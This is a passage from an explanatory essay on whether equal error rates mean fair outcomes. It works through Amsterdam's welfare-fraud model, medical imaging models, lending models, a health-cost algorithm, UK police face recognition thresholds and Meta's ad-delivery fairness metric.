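Among non-Dutch applicants, 53.04 per cent were flagged and 17.68 per cent were wrongly flagged, so 35.36 per cent were correctly flagged. Dividing 17.68 by the false positive rate of 0.4388 gives the share of negatives in the group, 40.3 per cent, which leaves 59.7 per cent positives. F1 is therefore 2 × 35.36 / (53.04 + 59.7), or 0.63.

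A non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order had a 44 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch applicant. Yet F1 was 0.12 higher for the non-Dutch group, because the model found a larger share of that group's real problems and its flags for that group were more often right. An auditor who compared F1 would have concluded that the model served Dutch applicants worse, while one who compared macro-F1 would have found almost no difference.

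The city's own measure showed that non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women more often than men.

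### Reweighting, and its effect on parents

The city then gave more weight in the training data to Western nationals whose applications were worth investigating and to non-Western nationals whose applications weren't. In testing, this nearly equalised the rates at which the two groups were wrongly flagged, and did the same for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The city didn't try to correct any other differences, and the difference between men and women remained.

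The gap in false positive rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also narrowed, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already right more often, so this second gap would be expected to grow if the model now required stronger evidence to flag them.

The reweighting didn't protect groups that the city hadn't chosen to balance, and full-time parents also lost out. They already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap. The city hadn't noticed because its bias analysis didn't look at whether applicants had children, as a spokesperson later confirmed. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that correcting for migration background might lead to worse treatment of smaller groups, such as migrant women.

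Lighthouse Reports concludes from these results that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another, and calls this mathematically guaranteed. That is wrong, because several gaps can narrow together, as they did when better data improved the school model. Suppose a better model made half as many wrongful flags and half as many misses in each group:

| Gap between non-Dutch and Dutch | First model | Half as many errors |
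|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 9.0 points |
| Recall | 14.8 points | 7.4 points |
| Wrong among those flagged | 6.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Flag rate | 18.5 points | 15.6 points |
| F1 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Amsterdam could have kept its original model and cancelled a random 30 per cent of the flags on non-Dutch applicants. This would have cut the gap in false positive rates to 5 points and the gap in flag rates to under 3, without changing how often a flag was wrong. F1 would have been 0.51 in both groups. Investigators would have missed more real problems among non-Dutch applicants, but the city would have avoided the trade-off that Lighthouse Reports describes as unavoidable. That trade-off came from the particular change Amsterdam made to the model.

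### The pilot

From June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, the city ran all incoming applications through the reweighted model. (The Algorithm Register gives the dates as April to July.) The group that was wrongly flagged more often changed from one stage to the next:

| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | women |
| First model, in testing | non-Dutch, by 30% | men, by 14% |
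| Reweighted model, in testing | about equal | men, as before |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | women, by 22% |

The model also failed in its main purpose. It flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs, although internal tests had suggested a 20 per cent improvement in accuracy.

The gap between men and women in the pilot may be partly noise, since the model scored only about 1,600 applications. Suppose 800 came from men and 800 from women. If the model had wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men and 12.2 per cent of the women, the difference would be 18 people, with a standard error of about 13. If both rates were twice as high, the difference would be just large enough to be statistically significant.

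The city's staff and politicians drew different conclusions. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, but he and others wanted about another year to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023 and later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against the same groups as the pilot model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that this was also a choice to accept bias.

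Lighthouse Reports could not examine individual applications because European data protection law prevented the city from sharing them. Instead, the reporters wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and sent back totals for eight ways of grouping applicants. The reporters acknowledge that this left them relying on the city's honesty, though they saw no sign of altered numbers. They were more worried that the city couldn't reproduce its split between training and test data, and that its new figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its bias report. Even this much access is unusual. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service based on five years of decisions, notes that independent evaluations of deployed systems in employment and welfare are still comparatively rare.

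### Training on a different population

More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 per cent of people on welfare. Lighthouse Reports suggests that this mismatch made the threshold too low for the pilot.

A standard correction for changed base rates shows how large the effect could be. It multiplies the odds implied by the score by the new odds of a positive, then divides by the old odds. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1. If half the training cases were positive but only 7 per cent of real applications were, the corrected odds would be 0.096 to 1, or a probability of about 9 per cent. The threshold would have had to be about 0.94 for a flag to mean a 56 per cent chance of a real problem. This calculation treats the caseworkers' flag rate as the true base rate, which nobody knows, but a threshold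 of 0.56 would be far too low for any base rate near 7 per cent.

A low threshold explains the extra investigations, but a fall in the base rate doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. If the reweighted model had equal wrongly flagged shares in a test with base rates of 0.60 and 0.47, as in the first model's figures, its false positive rate must have been about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. When few applications in either group are worth investigating, the wrongly flagged share is almost the same as the false positive rate. So if the error rates had stayed the same, the pilot should have shown a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but it showed one against Dutch applicants.

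Something else must have changed, unless the result was chance. One possible explanation is how the training cases were selected. They came from people someone had already decided to investigate, and those who had done nothing wrong may have looked more suspicious than ordinary applicants. The applicants may also have changed between the testing period and the summer of 2023. The pilot can't show which explanation is right.

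### Which kinds of parity survive a change in base rates?

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, studied what happens when base rates change by different amounts in different groups. In their example, a hospital trains a model on data from 2019, and by 2023 a disease has become much more common in one group but not in another. They assume that the features of sick people in each group stay the same, as do those of healthy people, and only the proportions change:

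P_new(X | Y, A) = P_old(X | Y, A),

where X stands for the features, Y for the true outcome and A for the group. Under this assumption, a fixed decision rule keeps the same recall and false positive rate in each group. If it satisfied equalised odds before the change, it still does afterwards.

Other criteria drift, because they also depend on the base rate. Suppose the model has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups, and the disease affects a tenth of each. It then becomes three times as common in group A:

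| | Both groups before | Group A after | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Flag rate | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Precision | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| F1 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Wrongly flagged share | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Before the change, the model met every criterion in the table. Afterwards, it has an F1 gap of 0.19, so a hospital monitoring F1 would get a false alarm about group B. Amsterdam's measure also changes, but only by 2 points here.

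Asiaee and Aryan also proved that an informative model can't keep equal flag rates after such a change, unless the changes in the two groups' base rates are in one particular ratio. In their simulations, the equalised-odds gap stayed at about 0.03 however much the base rates changed, while the gap in flag rates grew from near zero to more than 0.2. They also used real datasets, including census and COMPAS records, but resampled them to make the assumption hold. These experiments therefore confirm the algebra but don't show how often the assumption holds in practice.

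One proposal for organisations that must keep flag rates equal is to estimate the new base rates from unlabelled data and then reset each group's threshold. In one simulation, this cut the gap in flag rates from 0.106 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent, but it raised the equalised-odds gap from 0.029 to about 0.15.

The guarantee for equalised odds holds only while the decision rule stays the same. Lighthouse Reports says Amsterdam could easily have fixed the excess of flags by raising the threshold. That would have changed recall and the false positive rate in every group, possibly by different amounts, so the city would have had to test for parity again.

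### From one hospital to another

Hospitals differ in patients, equipment and disease rates all at once, so moving a medical model between them is a harder test than a change in base rates alone. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect one of three conditions or the absence of any abnormality. They used ordinary training and five alternatives, most meant to reduce differences between groups, and then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

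On the Boston data, some methods nearly closed the gaps in error rates with little loss of AUC, though fairer models had lower F1 scores on some tasks. Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC elsewhere too. Fairness was much less predictable. The researchers examined 16 combinations of a task and a demographic attribute, and for each one calculated the correlation between the models' gaps in Boston and their gaps elsewhere:

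- For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation was 0.98, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would have worked well.
- For collapsed lung, with patients grouped by sex and race together, it was −0.50, so the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.
- In total, five of the 16 correlations were negative and another three were positive but below 0.5.

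Error rates that are almost equal at one site can diverge at another. Yang and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from Stanford to recognise patients with no abnormality, so a false positive was a sick patient classified as healthy. At Stanford, the false positive rates for men and women were almost identical. In Boston, the rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

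Some of this change may come from the thresholds, because Yang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised F1 separately for each dataset, and that threshold depends on the base rate. In the Stanford dataset, 10 per cent of images were free of abnormalities, compared with 40 per cent in the Boston dataset. Maximising F1 where healthy patients are more common generally means calling more people healthy, which would raise the false positive rate for both sexes. A hospital that kept its original threshold might see a smaller change.

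The team also asked how a developer should choose a model for hospitals whose data aren't available yet. Across 42 test settings, gaps outside Boston were smaller on average when they chose, from the models with a good enough AUC, the one whose internal representation contained the least information about patients' demographic attributes. This worked better than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Yang and colleagues caution that removing this information can be a mistake when an attribute affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer.

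Later studies have had mixed results. *FairREAD* (2024), a method that removes demographic information from an image's representation and then adds it back in a controlled way, was trained on the Stanford X-rays and tested on those from Boston, where it beat every method it was compared with on both performance and fairness. The comparison covered only two conditions, because some groups had too few patients with the others. It also doesn't show that the gap between groups was as small in Boston as at Stanford. *FairGen* (2026) creates synthetic medical images to even out the training data. On three outside datasets, its accuracy remained competitive, but its fairness was better on some metrics and worse on others.

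A hospital adopting a model can check whether parity holds there only if it has correct diagnoses to compare with the model's predictions. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) gives the example of a model that works equally well for boys and girls at a children's hospital. Adults have different anatomy and disease rates, so an adult hospital would need a new audit, but it may have no expert labels, which are expensive. Researchers have developed ways to estimate performance gaps without labels, and these seem to work for certain tasks.

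Few developers have tested a correction in use. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that identify which view of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. Only 27 tested the model at a centre that hadn't supplied training data, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 points. Eleven compared results across groups of mothers or stages of pregnancy, and five of those found significant accuracy gaps of more than 5 points. None of the 78 set a fairness threshold in advance or tested a remedy on patients who arrived after the developers had settled on it.

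## Do smaller gaps in error rates mean less harm to people?

Even when parity in testing holds in use, it only constrains how often a model errs in each group. The harm also depends on how badly each error hurts the person affected and on how many people in each group the model is used on.

### Adding up the cost of errors

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, give each combination of decision and true outcome its own cost to the person concerned, then average these costs over the group. Suppose that correct decisions cost nothing, and that only a share e of a group's n members ever come before the model. The group's total expected harm is then

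H = n · e · [π · (1 − TPR) · c_miss + (1 − π) · FPR · c_flag],

where π is the base rate among the people screened, c_miss is the cost of a miss and c_flag is the cost of a wrongful flag. Equal error rates settle only two of these seven quantities.

A welfare-fraud model with the same error rates in two districts can still do more harm in one of them. A missed fraud doesn't hurt the claimant, so the harm to claimants comes from wrongful flags. If more people claim benefits in District A, the model can wrongly flag more people there. A suspended payment also does more damage in District A if fewer families there have savings.

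| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Claimants screened | 2,000 | 500 |
| Honest claimants | 1,800 | 450 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Wrongly investigated | 180 | 45 |
| Cost of each wrongful investigation | €400 | €100 |
| Total harm | €72,000 | €4,500 |

The parity gap is zero, but District A bears sixteen times the harm. To equalise the harm, the city would have to make District A's false positive rate a sixteenth of District B's.

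Not all of this difference is unfair. A larger group suffers more in total because it is larger, and people who claim benefits more often also receive more from the system. Unequal exposure is harder to defend when officials choose whom to expose. In South Wales, police officers can photograph someone with a smartphone and have an algorithm compare the face with custody photographs. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) relays the Guardian's report on the force's own figures. Ethnic minority people make up about 7 per cent of the local population and 11 per cent of those arrested, but they were 24 per cent of those whom officers chose to check in 2025. If the algorithm's false positive rate were identical for everyone, an ethnic minority resident would still be about four times as likely as a white resident to face a false match. Officers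 made only 271 checks, so few people would be affected.

### Loans that lower credit scores

A fairness metric can count a decision as a benefit when it harms the person. Equal opportunity treats a loan as a benefit, but a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than if the bank had refused. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) used a model of lending to work out when parity helps the disadvantaged group and when it harms that group.

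Let ρ(x) be the chance that someone with credit score x repays. Repaying raises the score by c₊ and defaulting changes it by c₋, which is negative. On average, a loan therefore changes the borrower's score by

Δ(x) = c₊ · ρ(x) + c₋ · (1 − ρ(x)).

The group's average score changes by the sum of p(x) · τ(x) · Δ(x) over all scores, where p(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the bank lends to them, and Δ(x) is the expected change in their score if they get a loan. The bank's profit is a similar sum, based on what the bank gains from a repaid loan and loses on a default. Liu and colleagues assume that the ratio of the loss from default to the gain from repayment is larger for the bank than for the borrower. Every loan that the bank expects to profit from then raises the borrower's expected score, so a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average,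 though it turns away some people whom a loan would have helped.

Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, while the bank earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. Borrowers gain on average if their chance of repaying is above 67 per cent, but the bank profits on average only if it is above 80 per cent. In the disadvantaged group, 20 per cent of people have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 20 per cent have a 75 per cent chance, and 60 per cent have a 20 per cent chance. In the advantaged group, 60 per cent have a 90 per cent chance and 40 per cent have a 70 per cent chance.

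| Rule the bank follows | Disadvantaged group's share of all customers | Share of that group given loans | Change in its average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | any | 20% | +10.5 |
| Equal recall | 10% | 36% | +13.4 |
| Equal lending rates | 10% | 60% | −6.8 |
| Equal lending rates | 20% | 40% | +14.3 |

Equal recall helps here because it extends loans to people with a 75 per cent chance of repaying. Equal lending rates leave no gap in lending between the groups, but whether they help or harm depends on the size of the disadvantaged group. When that group is a tenth of customers, the bank would lose too much by refusing profitable loans to the majority, so it raises the minority's lending rate to 60 per cent and lends to many people who will default. When the group is a fifth of customers, those defaults would cost the bank more than the refused loans, so it cuts lending to the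 majority instead.

The group's position in this example improves at lending rates below 54 per cent and worsens above that. Above 44 per cent, the group fares worse than it would with a bank that followed no fairness rule. Liu and colleagues proved that equal lending rates and equal recall can each improve the disadvantaged group's position, leave it unchanged or worsen it. They also found cases in which equal recall harms the group while equal lending rates help it. Equal recall can also reduce lending to the group. This happens when the group is very unequal and the bank therefore already lends to a larger share of its good borrowers than of the majority's.

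The case for parity is stronger if the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay. The bank then lends the group too little, so a rule that increases lending is less likely to increase it too much. Experiments with American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory, though Liu and colleagues had to assume how much a loan changes a score. A bank that knew how much loans change scores wouldn't need a parity constraint, because it could choose the lending rate that raises the group's average score most for a given loss of profit.

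The model covers a single round of lending. It rests on the assumptions that a refusal has no effect on average and that people with the same score are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. The second assumption is hard to check when base rates are disputed. A credit score is also a narrow measure of how someone's life is going, since a loan that pays for an operation may leave the borrower better off even if they default.

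Later research follows the consequences further. Valdrighi and colleagues asked whether a fairer policy could turn out better for the lender as well, once its decisions have changed who applies. In their model the lender minimises

(1 − λ) · its own loss + λ · unfairness,

so that a larger λ gives fairness more weight. On the original data, more fairness always means a greater loss. After the loans have changed people's scores, this may no longer be true. Suppose unfairness means the burden on the worst-off group, and that lending to disadvantaged applicants at the bank's break-even point leaves them cheaper to serve than refusing them would. Then every λ below a certain level is a mistake for both sides, because some larger λ would have served the applicants and the lender at least as well, and one of them better. If unfairness means the gap between groups, the lender's gain on the disadvantaged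 group must also outweigh its loss on the other, since closing a gap can reduce lending to the better-off group.

One of their results is that a lender's loss, when it counts only wrong decisions, can fall because applicants have become less creditworthy. It is easier to correctly refuse someone whose finances have collapsed than to classify someone with an even chance of repaying. Error rates measured after a few years could therefore improve because people's finances had worsened.

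### When the label measures the wrong thing

Every error rate compares a model's decisions with a label. If the label doesn't measure what matters to the people affected, a model can have equal error rates across groups and still do serious harm. A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as additional nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

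The program was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted each patient's health care costs. Those costs depend on how much care people receive as well as how ill they are, and Black patients received less care than equally ill white patients. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Yet at the score that automatically qualified patients for the program, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic conditions than white patients.

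A simplified case shows why a parity test on costs would have missed this. Suppose there are 1,000 patients in each group, 200 of whom have serious needs. Ninety per cent of the white patients with serious needs go on to have high costs, compared with 60 per cent of the Black patients, and nobody else does. An algorithm that predicts high costs perfectly gives these results:

| | White patients | Black patients |
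|---|---|---|
| Measured against high costs: recall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Measured against high costs: F1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Measured against serious need: recall | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Measured against serious need: F1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Patients in need whom it misses | 20 | 80 |

Training methods that equalise errors on the cost label couldn't help, because there are no errors left to equalise. A more accurate model of costs wouldn't help either.

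Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by simulation. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This increase measures how far the original selection was from one based on illness, not how many people's health improved. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as costs, the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, fell by 84 per cent. That fix was possible only because someone had compared the label with other medical records and noticed it was wrong.

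### UK police face recognition

A gap in error rates sometimes does correspond to a harm. British police compare images of unknown suspects, often from security cameras, with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test of the algorithm. A search returns a list of possible matches, and an innocent person on the list may become a suspect. The label is also reliable, because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact.

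The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that test. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images, divided equally by sex and among three ethnic groups. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent in another 3,914, where anybody returned was a false match. A threshold sets how similar two faces must be before the system returns a match.

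| Threshold | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct match found, all volunteers | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| False match: Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0% |
| False match: Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| False match: Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0% | 0% |
| False match: Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
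| False match: white women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| False match: white men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.90, the gap in false match rates between Black women and white men shrank from 63 percentage points to zero, and every group had fewer false matches. Comparing the groups by ratio would be misleading, because a false match was about four times as common for Black volunteers as for white volunteers at 0.70 and more than a hundred times as common at 0.80, even though false matches became much rarer for both.

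Equalised odds would also mislead here. At a threshold of 0.90, where there were no false matches, the system found 99 per cent of Asian men but only 83 per cent of Black men. That is a large gap in recall, but the people the system misses are those the police are looking for. The harm from missing them falls on victims and the public, so it belongs in a different group's total in the formula for harm.

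The false match rates are grouped by the people whose images police search for, but the people harmed are those in the database who resemble them. The two usually belong to the same demographic group, so the harm to each group also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that each group's share of searches equalled its share of arrests. White men would account for 69 per cent of arrests and 29 per cent of false top matches, Asian men for 7 and 27 per cent, and Black women for 1 and 9 per cent. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women would have made up 37 per cent of the false top matches. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the bias of the algorithm. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test database and has a different mix of people,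 so the actual numbers will differ.

### What the police did with the threshold

The police have not published their threshold in either document, but the Home Office says the algorithm found the right person in over 99 per cent of searches at the setting in use. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the disparities were large.

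Wilding and Boffey reported in December 2025 (*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*) that forces had successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The laboratory's figures show why a stricter threshold would prompt that complaint. Suppose police run 1,000 searches and half of the people they are looking for are in the database. About 662 searches would produce a name at a threshold of 0.70, compared with 460 at 0.90. Investigators would lose 202 leads, 163 of which would have pointed to an innocent person.

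The police have a reasonable argument against a strict threshold. The laboratory's photographs were generally clear, and genuine matches from a blurred security camera would score lower, so a strict threshold would miss more of them than the test results indicate. The police also argue that people check every result. The Home Office says a trained operator and an investigating officer must each review a possible match, and that officers must look for other evidence before acting. If these checks always worked, a false match would waste only a few minutes of police time.

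The police inspectorate for England and Wales, which investigated at the Home Office's request, reported in November 2026 that the checks don't always work. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, some investigators didn't know that a match is only a lead and not evidence. Some made too few further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Officers also searched with blurred images and images containing several faces. The inspectors warned of a risk of wrongful arrests and found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag ethnic minority people.

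CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, quotes the inspectorate's figures for the year to March 2026. Police made 291,341 searches, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. The post gives no figure for how many of those matches were correct.

So a larger gap means a greater risk of harm, but nobody has yet shown how much harm followed. When the laboratory's results came out, the APCC, the association of elected police commissioners, said there was no evidence of adverse impact in any individual case, and attributed this to luck rather than design. The harm is better documented elsewhere. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that known wrongful matches and arrests have mostly involved people who aren't white, though police also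 wrongly jailed a white grandmother from Tennessee for nearly six months.

The data protection regulator's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (ICO, 2026) records that Essex Police paused its live face recognition, which scans passers-by, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. The Home Office has bought a replacement for the national algorithm, and its summary of the test says the new system is highly accurate at some settings, with no significant difference between groups. This is encouraging, but error rates can still differ when a test finds no significant difference. When the old algorithm was tested at a threshold of 0.85, the false match rate was 1.2 per cent for Black women and zero for white men, and the laboratory considered the differences at that threshold too small to be assessed as significant.

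### Fairer delivery, fewer people reached

A parity target can also be met in a way that leaves people with less. In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in how its system chose who saw housing advertisements. The settlement's metric concerns delivery and not classification errors, because there is no true label for who ought to see an ad. It compares an ad's actual audience with the audience that was eligible to see it:

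variance = ½ · Σ |eligible share − delivered share|, summed over the groups.

An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, weighted by how many ads each person usually sees, but men receive 40 per cent of the impressions, the variance is 10 per cent. Among ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta must keep the variance by sex at or below 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of ads, and the variance by estimated race at or below that level for 81 per cent.

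*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) identifies several ways to meet these targets without helping anybody. The metric counts impressions, so a platform can show an ad again to women who have already seen it. The metric also gives an ad with a thousand impressions the same weight as one with a million, so a platform can correct only the small ones. Finally, it permits levelling down. If an ad for a flat reaches 6,000 men and 4,000 women, hiding it from 2,000 of the men reduces the variance from 0.1 to zero without showing the ad to any more women.

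The existence of these loopholes doesn't show that Meta used them. To test the system in practice, Imana and colleagues ran pairs of identical ads, one with Meta's correction and one without. The correction did reduce the variance. But it works by changing the amount that Meta bids on the advertiser's behalf for each chance to show the ad, and it made each person more expensive to reach, so fewer people saw the ad for the same budget.

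The external reviewer who checks compliance wouldn't notice the loss, because the reviewer recalculates the metric from figures that Meta supplies and receives no information about costs. The loss was also avoidable. The researchers tried an alternative that splits an advertiser's budget between groups, and it reached more people in every group and cost less than Meta's system. The evaluation measured only exposure to ads, so it doesn't show whether anyone found or missed a home as a result.

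### Weighting errors by harm

If the trouble with parity metrics is that they ignore costs, one answer is to put the costs in. Medical statisticians do this with a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = (TP − FP · t / (1 − t)) / n,

where t is the lowest risk at which treatment is worthwhile. If doctors would accept up to four needless biopsies to find one cancer, t is 0.2 and each false positive counts for a quarter of a true positive. If they would accept only one, t is 0.5 and both count the same.

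Suppose a cancer screening program has the same error rates in two groups, and the same counts as the school model. For every 1,000 people screened, it finds 400 cancers and leads to 50 needless biopsies in the group with the higher base rate, compared with 80 cancers and 90 needless biopsies in the other group.

| Needless biopsies acceptable per cancer found | Net benefit per 1,000, higher base rate | Net benefit per 1,000, lower base rate |
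|---|---|---|
| 4 | 387.5 | 57.5 |
| 1 | 350 | −10 |

If a needless biopsy does as much harm as finding a cancer does good, the second group would be better off without this program, even though it satisfies equalised odds. Net benefit is positive only when precision is higher than t, so precision matters to the people screened as well as to the hospital's budget. Choosing t is difficult, and it may reasonably differ between patients.

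*HALF* applies weights to whole tasks. It gives a weight of 3 to severe harms, which cover medicine, law, recruitment and mental health, 2 to moderate ones such as education and translation, and 1 to news summaries and general chatbots. Each of its 12 datasets produces a fairness score s between 0 and 1, and the overall result is

HALF = 100 · Σ w·s / Σ w.

The benchmark's creators say that weighting changes the ranking of the eight language models they tested in 2025. They cite GPT-4.1, which scores 60.3 unweighted and 47.5 weighted. But the published unweighted scores don't match the average of the dataset scores beside them. Averaging those dataset scores gives GPT-4.1 an unweighted score of 48.6, and it ranks fifth of eight with or without the weights. Weighting still swaps two pairs of neighbouring models, but the models in each pair are within about two points of each other.

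The effect is small because half of the datasets are in the severe category and dominate the average either way. The creators acknowledge that the weights are their own judgement. A more basic limit is that the weights apply to the subject area, not the type of error. Three of the severe scores come from F1, where a missed suicide risk and a false alarm count equally.

### Measuring what happens to people

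To find out whether a parity intervention reduced harm, researchers would have to compare outcomes for people with and without it. Imana and colleagues come close with their paired ads, but they measure how many people the ads reached, not how many found housing. Liu and colleagues and Valdrighi and colleagues model the effects of loans instead of observing them, and the rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent in the health study comes from a simulation. Amsterdam's pilot recorded who was wrongly flagged, but not how an investigation affected their income or health.

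The replacement of the British police algorithm is a chance to measure harm to people more directly. Forces could record how many people they questioned or arrested after a false match, by ethnicity and sex, for a year before the change and a year after it. If forces switched at different times, researchers could compare those using the old and new systems in the same months, so that other changes in policing didn't distort the result. Current records wouldn't support such a study. According to CaraComp, inspectors found that police don't always log their searches, and someone could become a suspect with no record of why.
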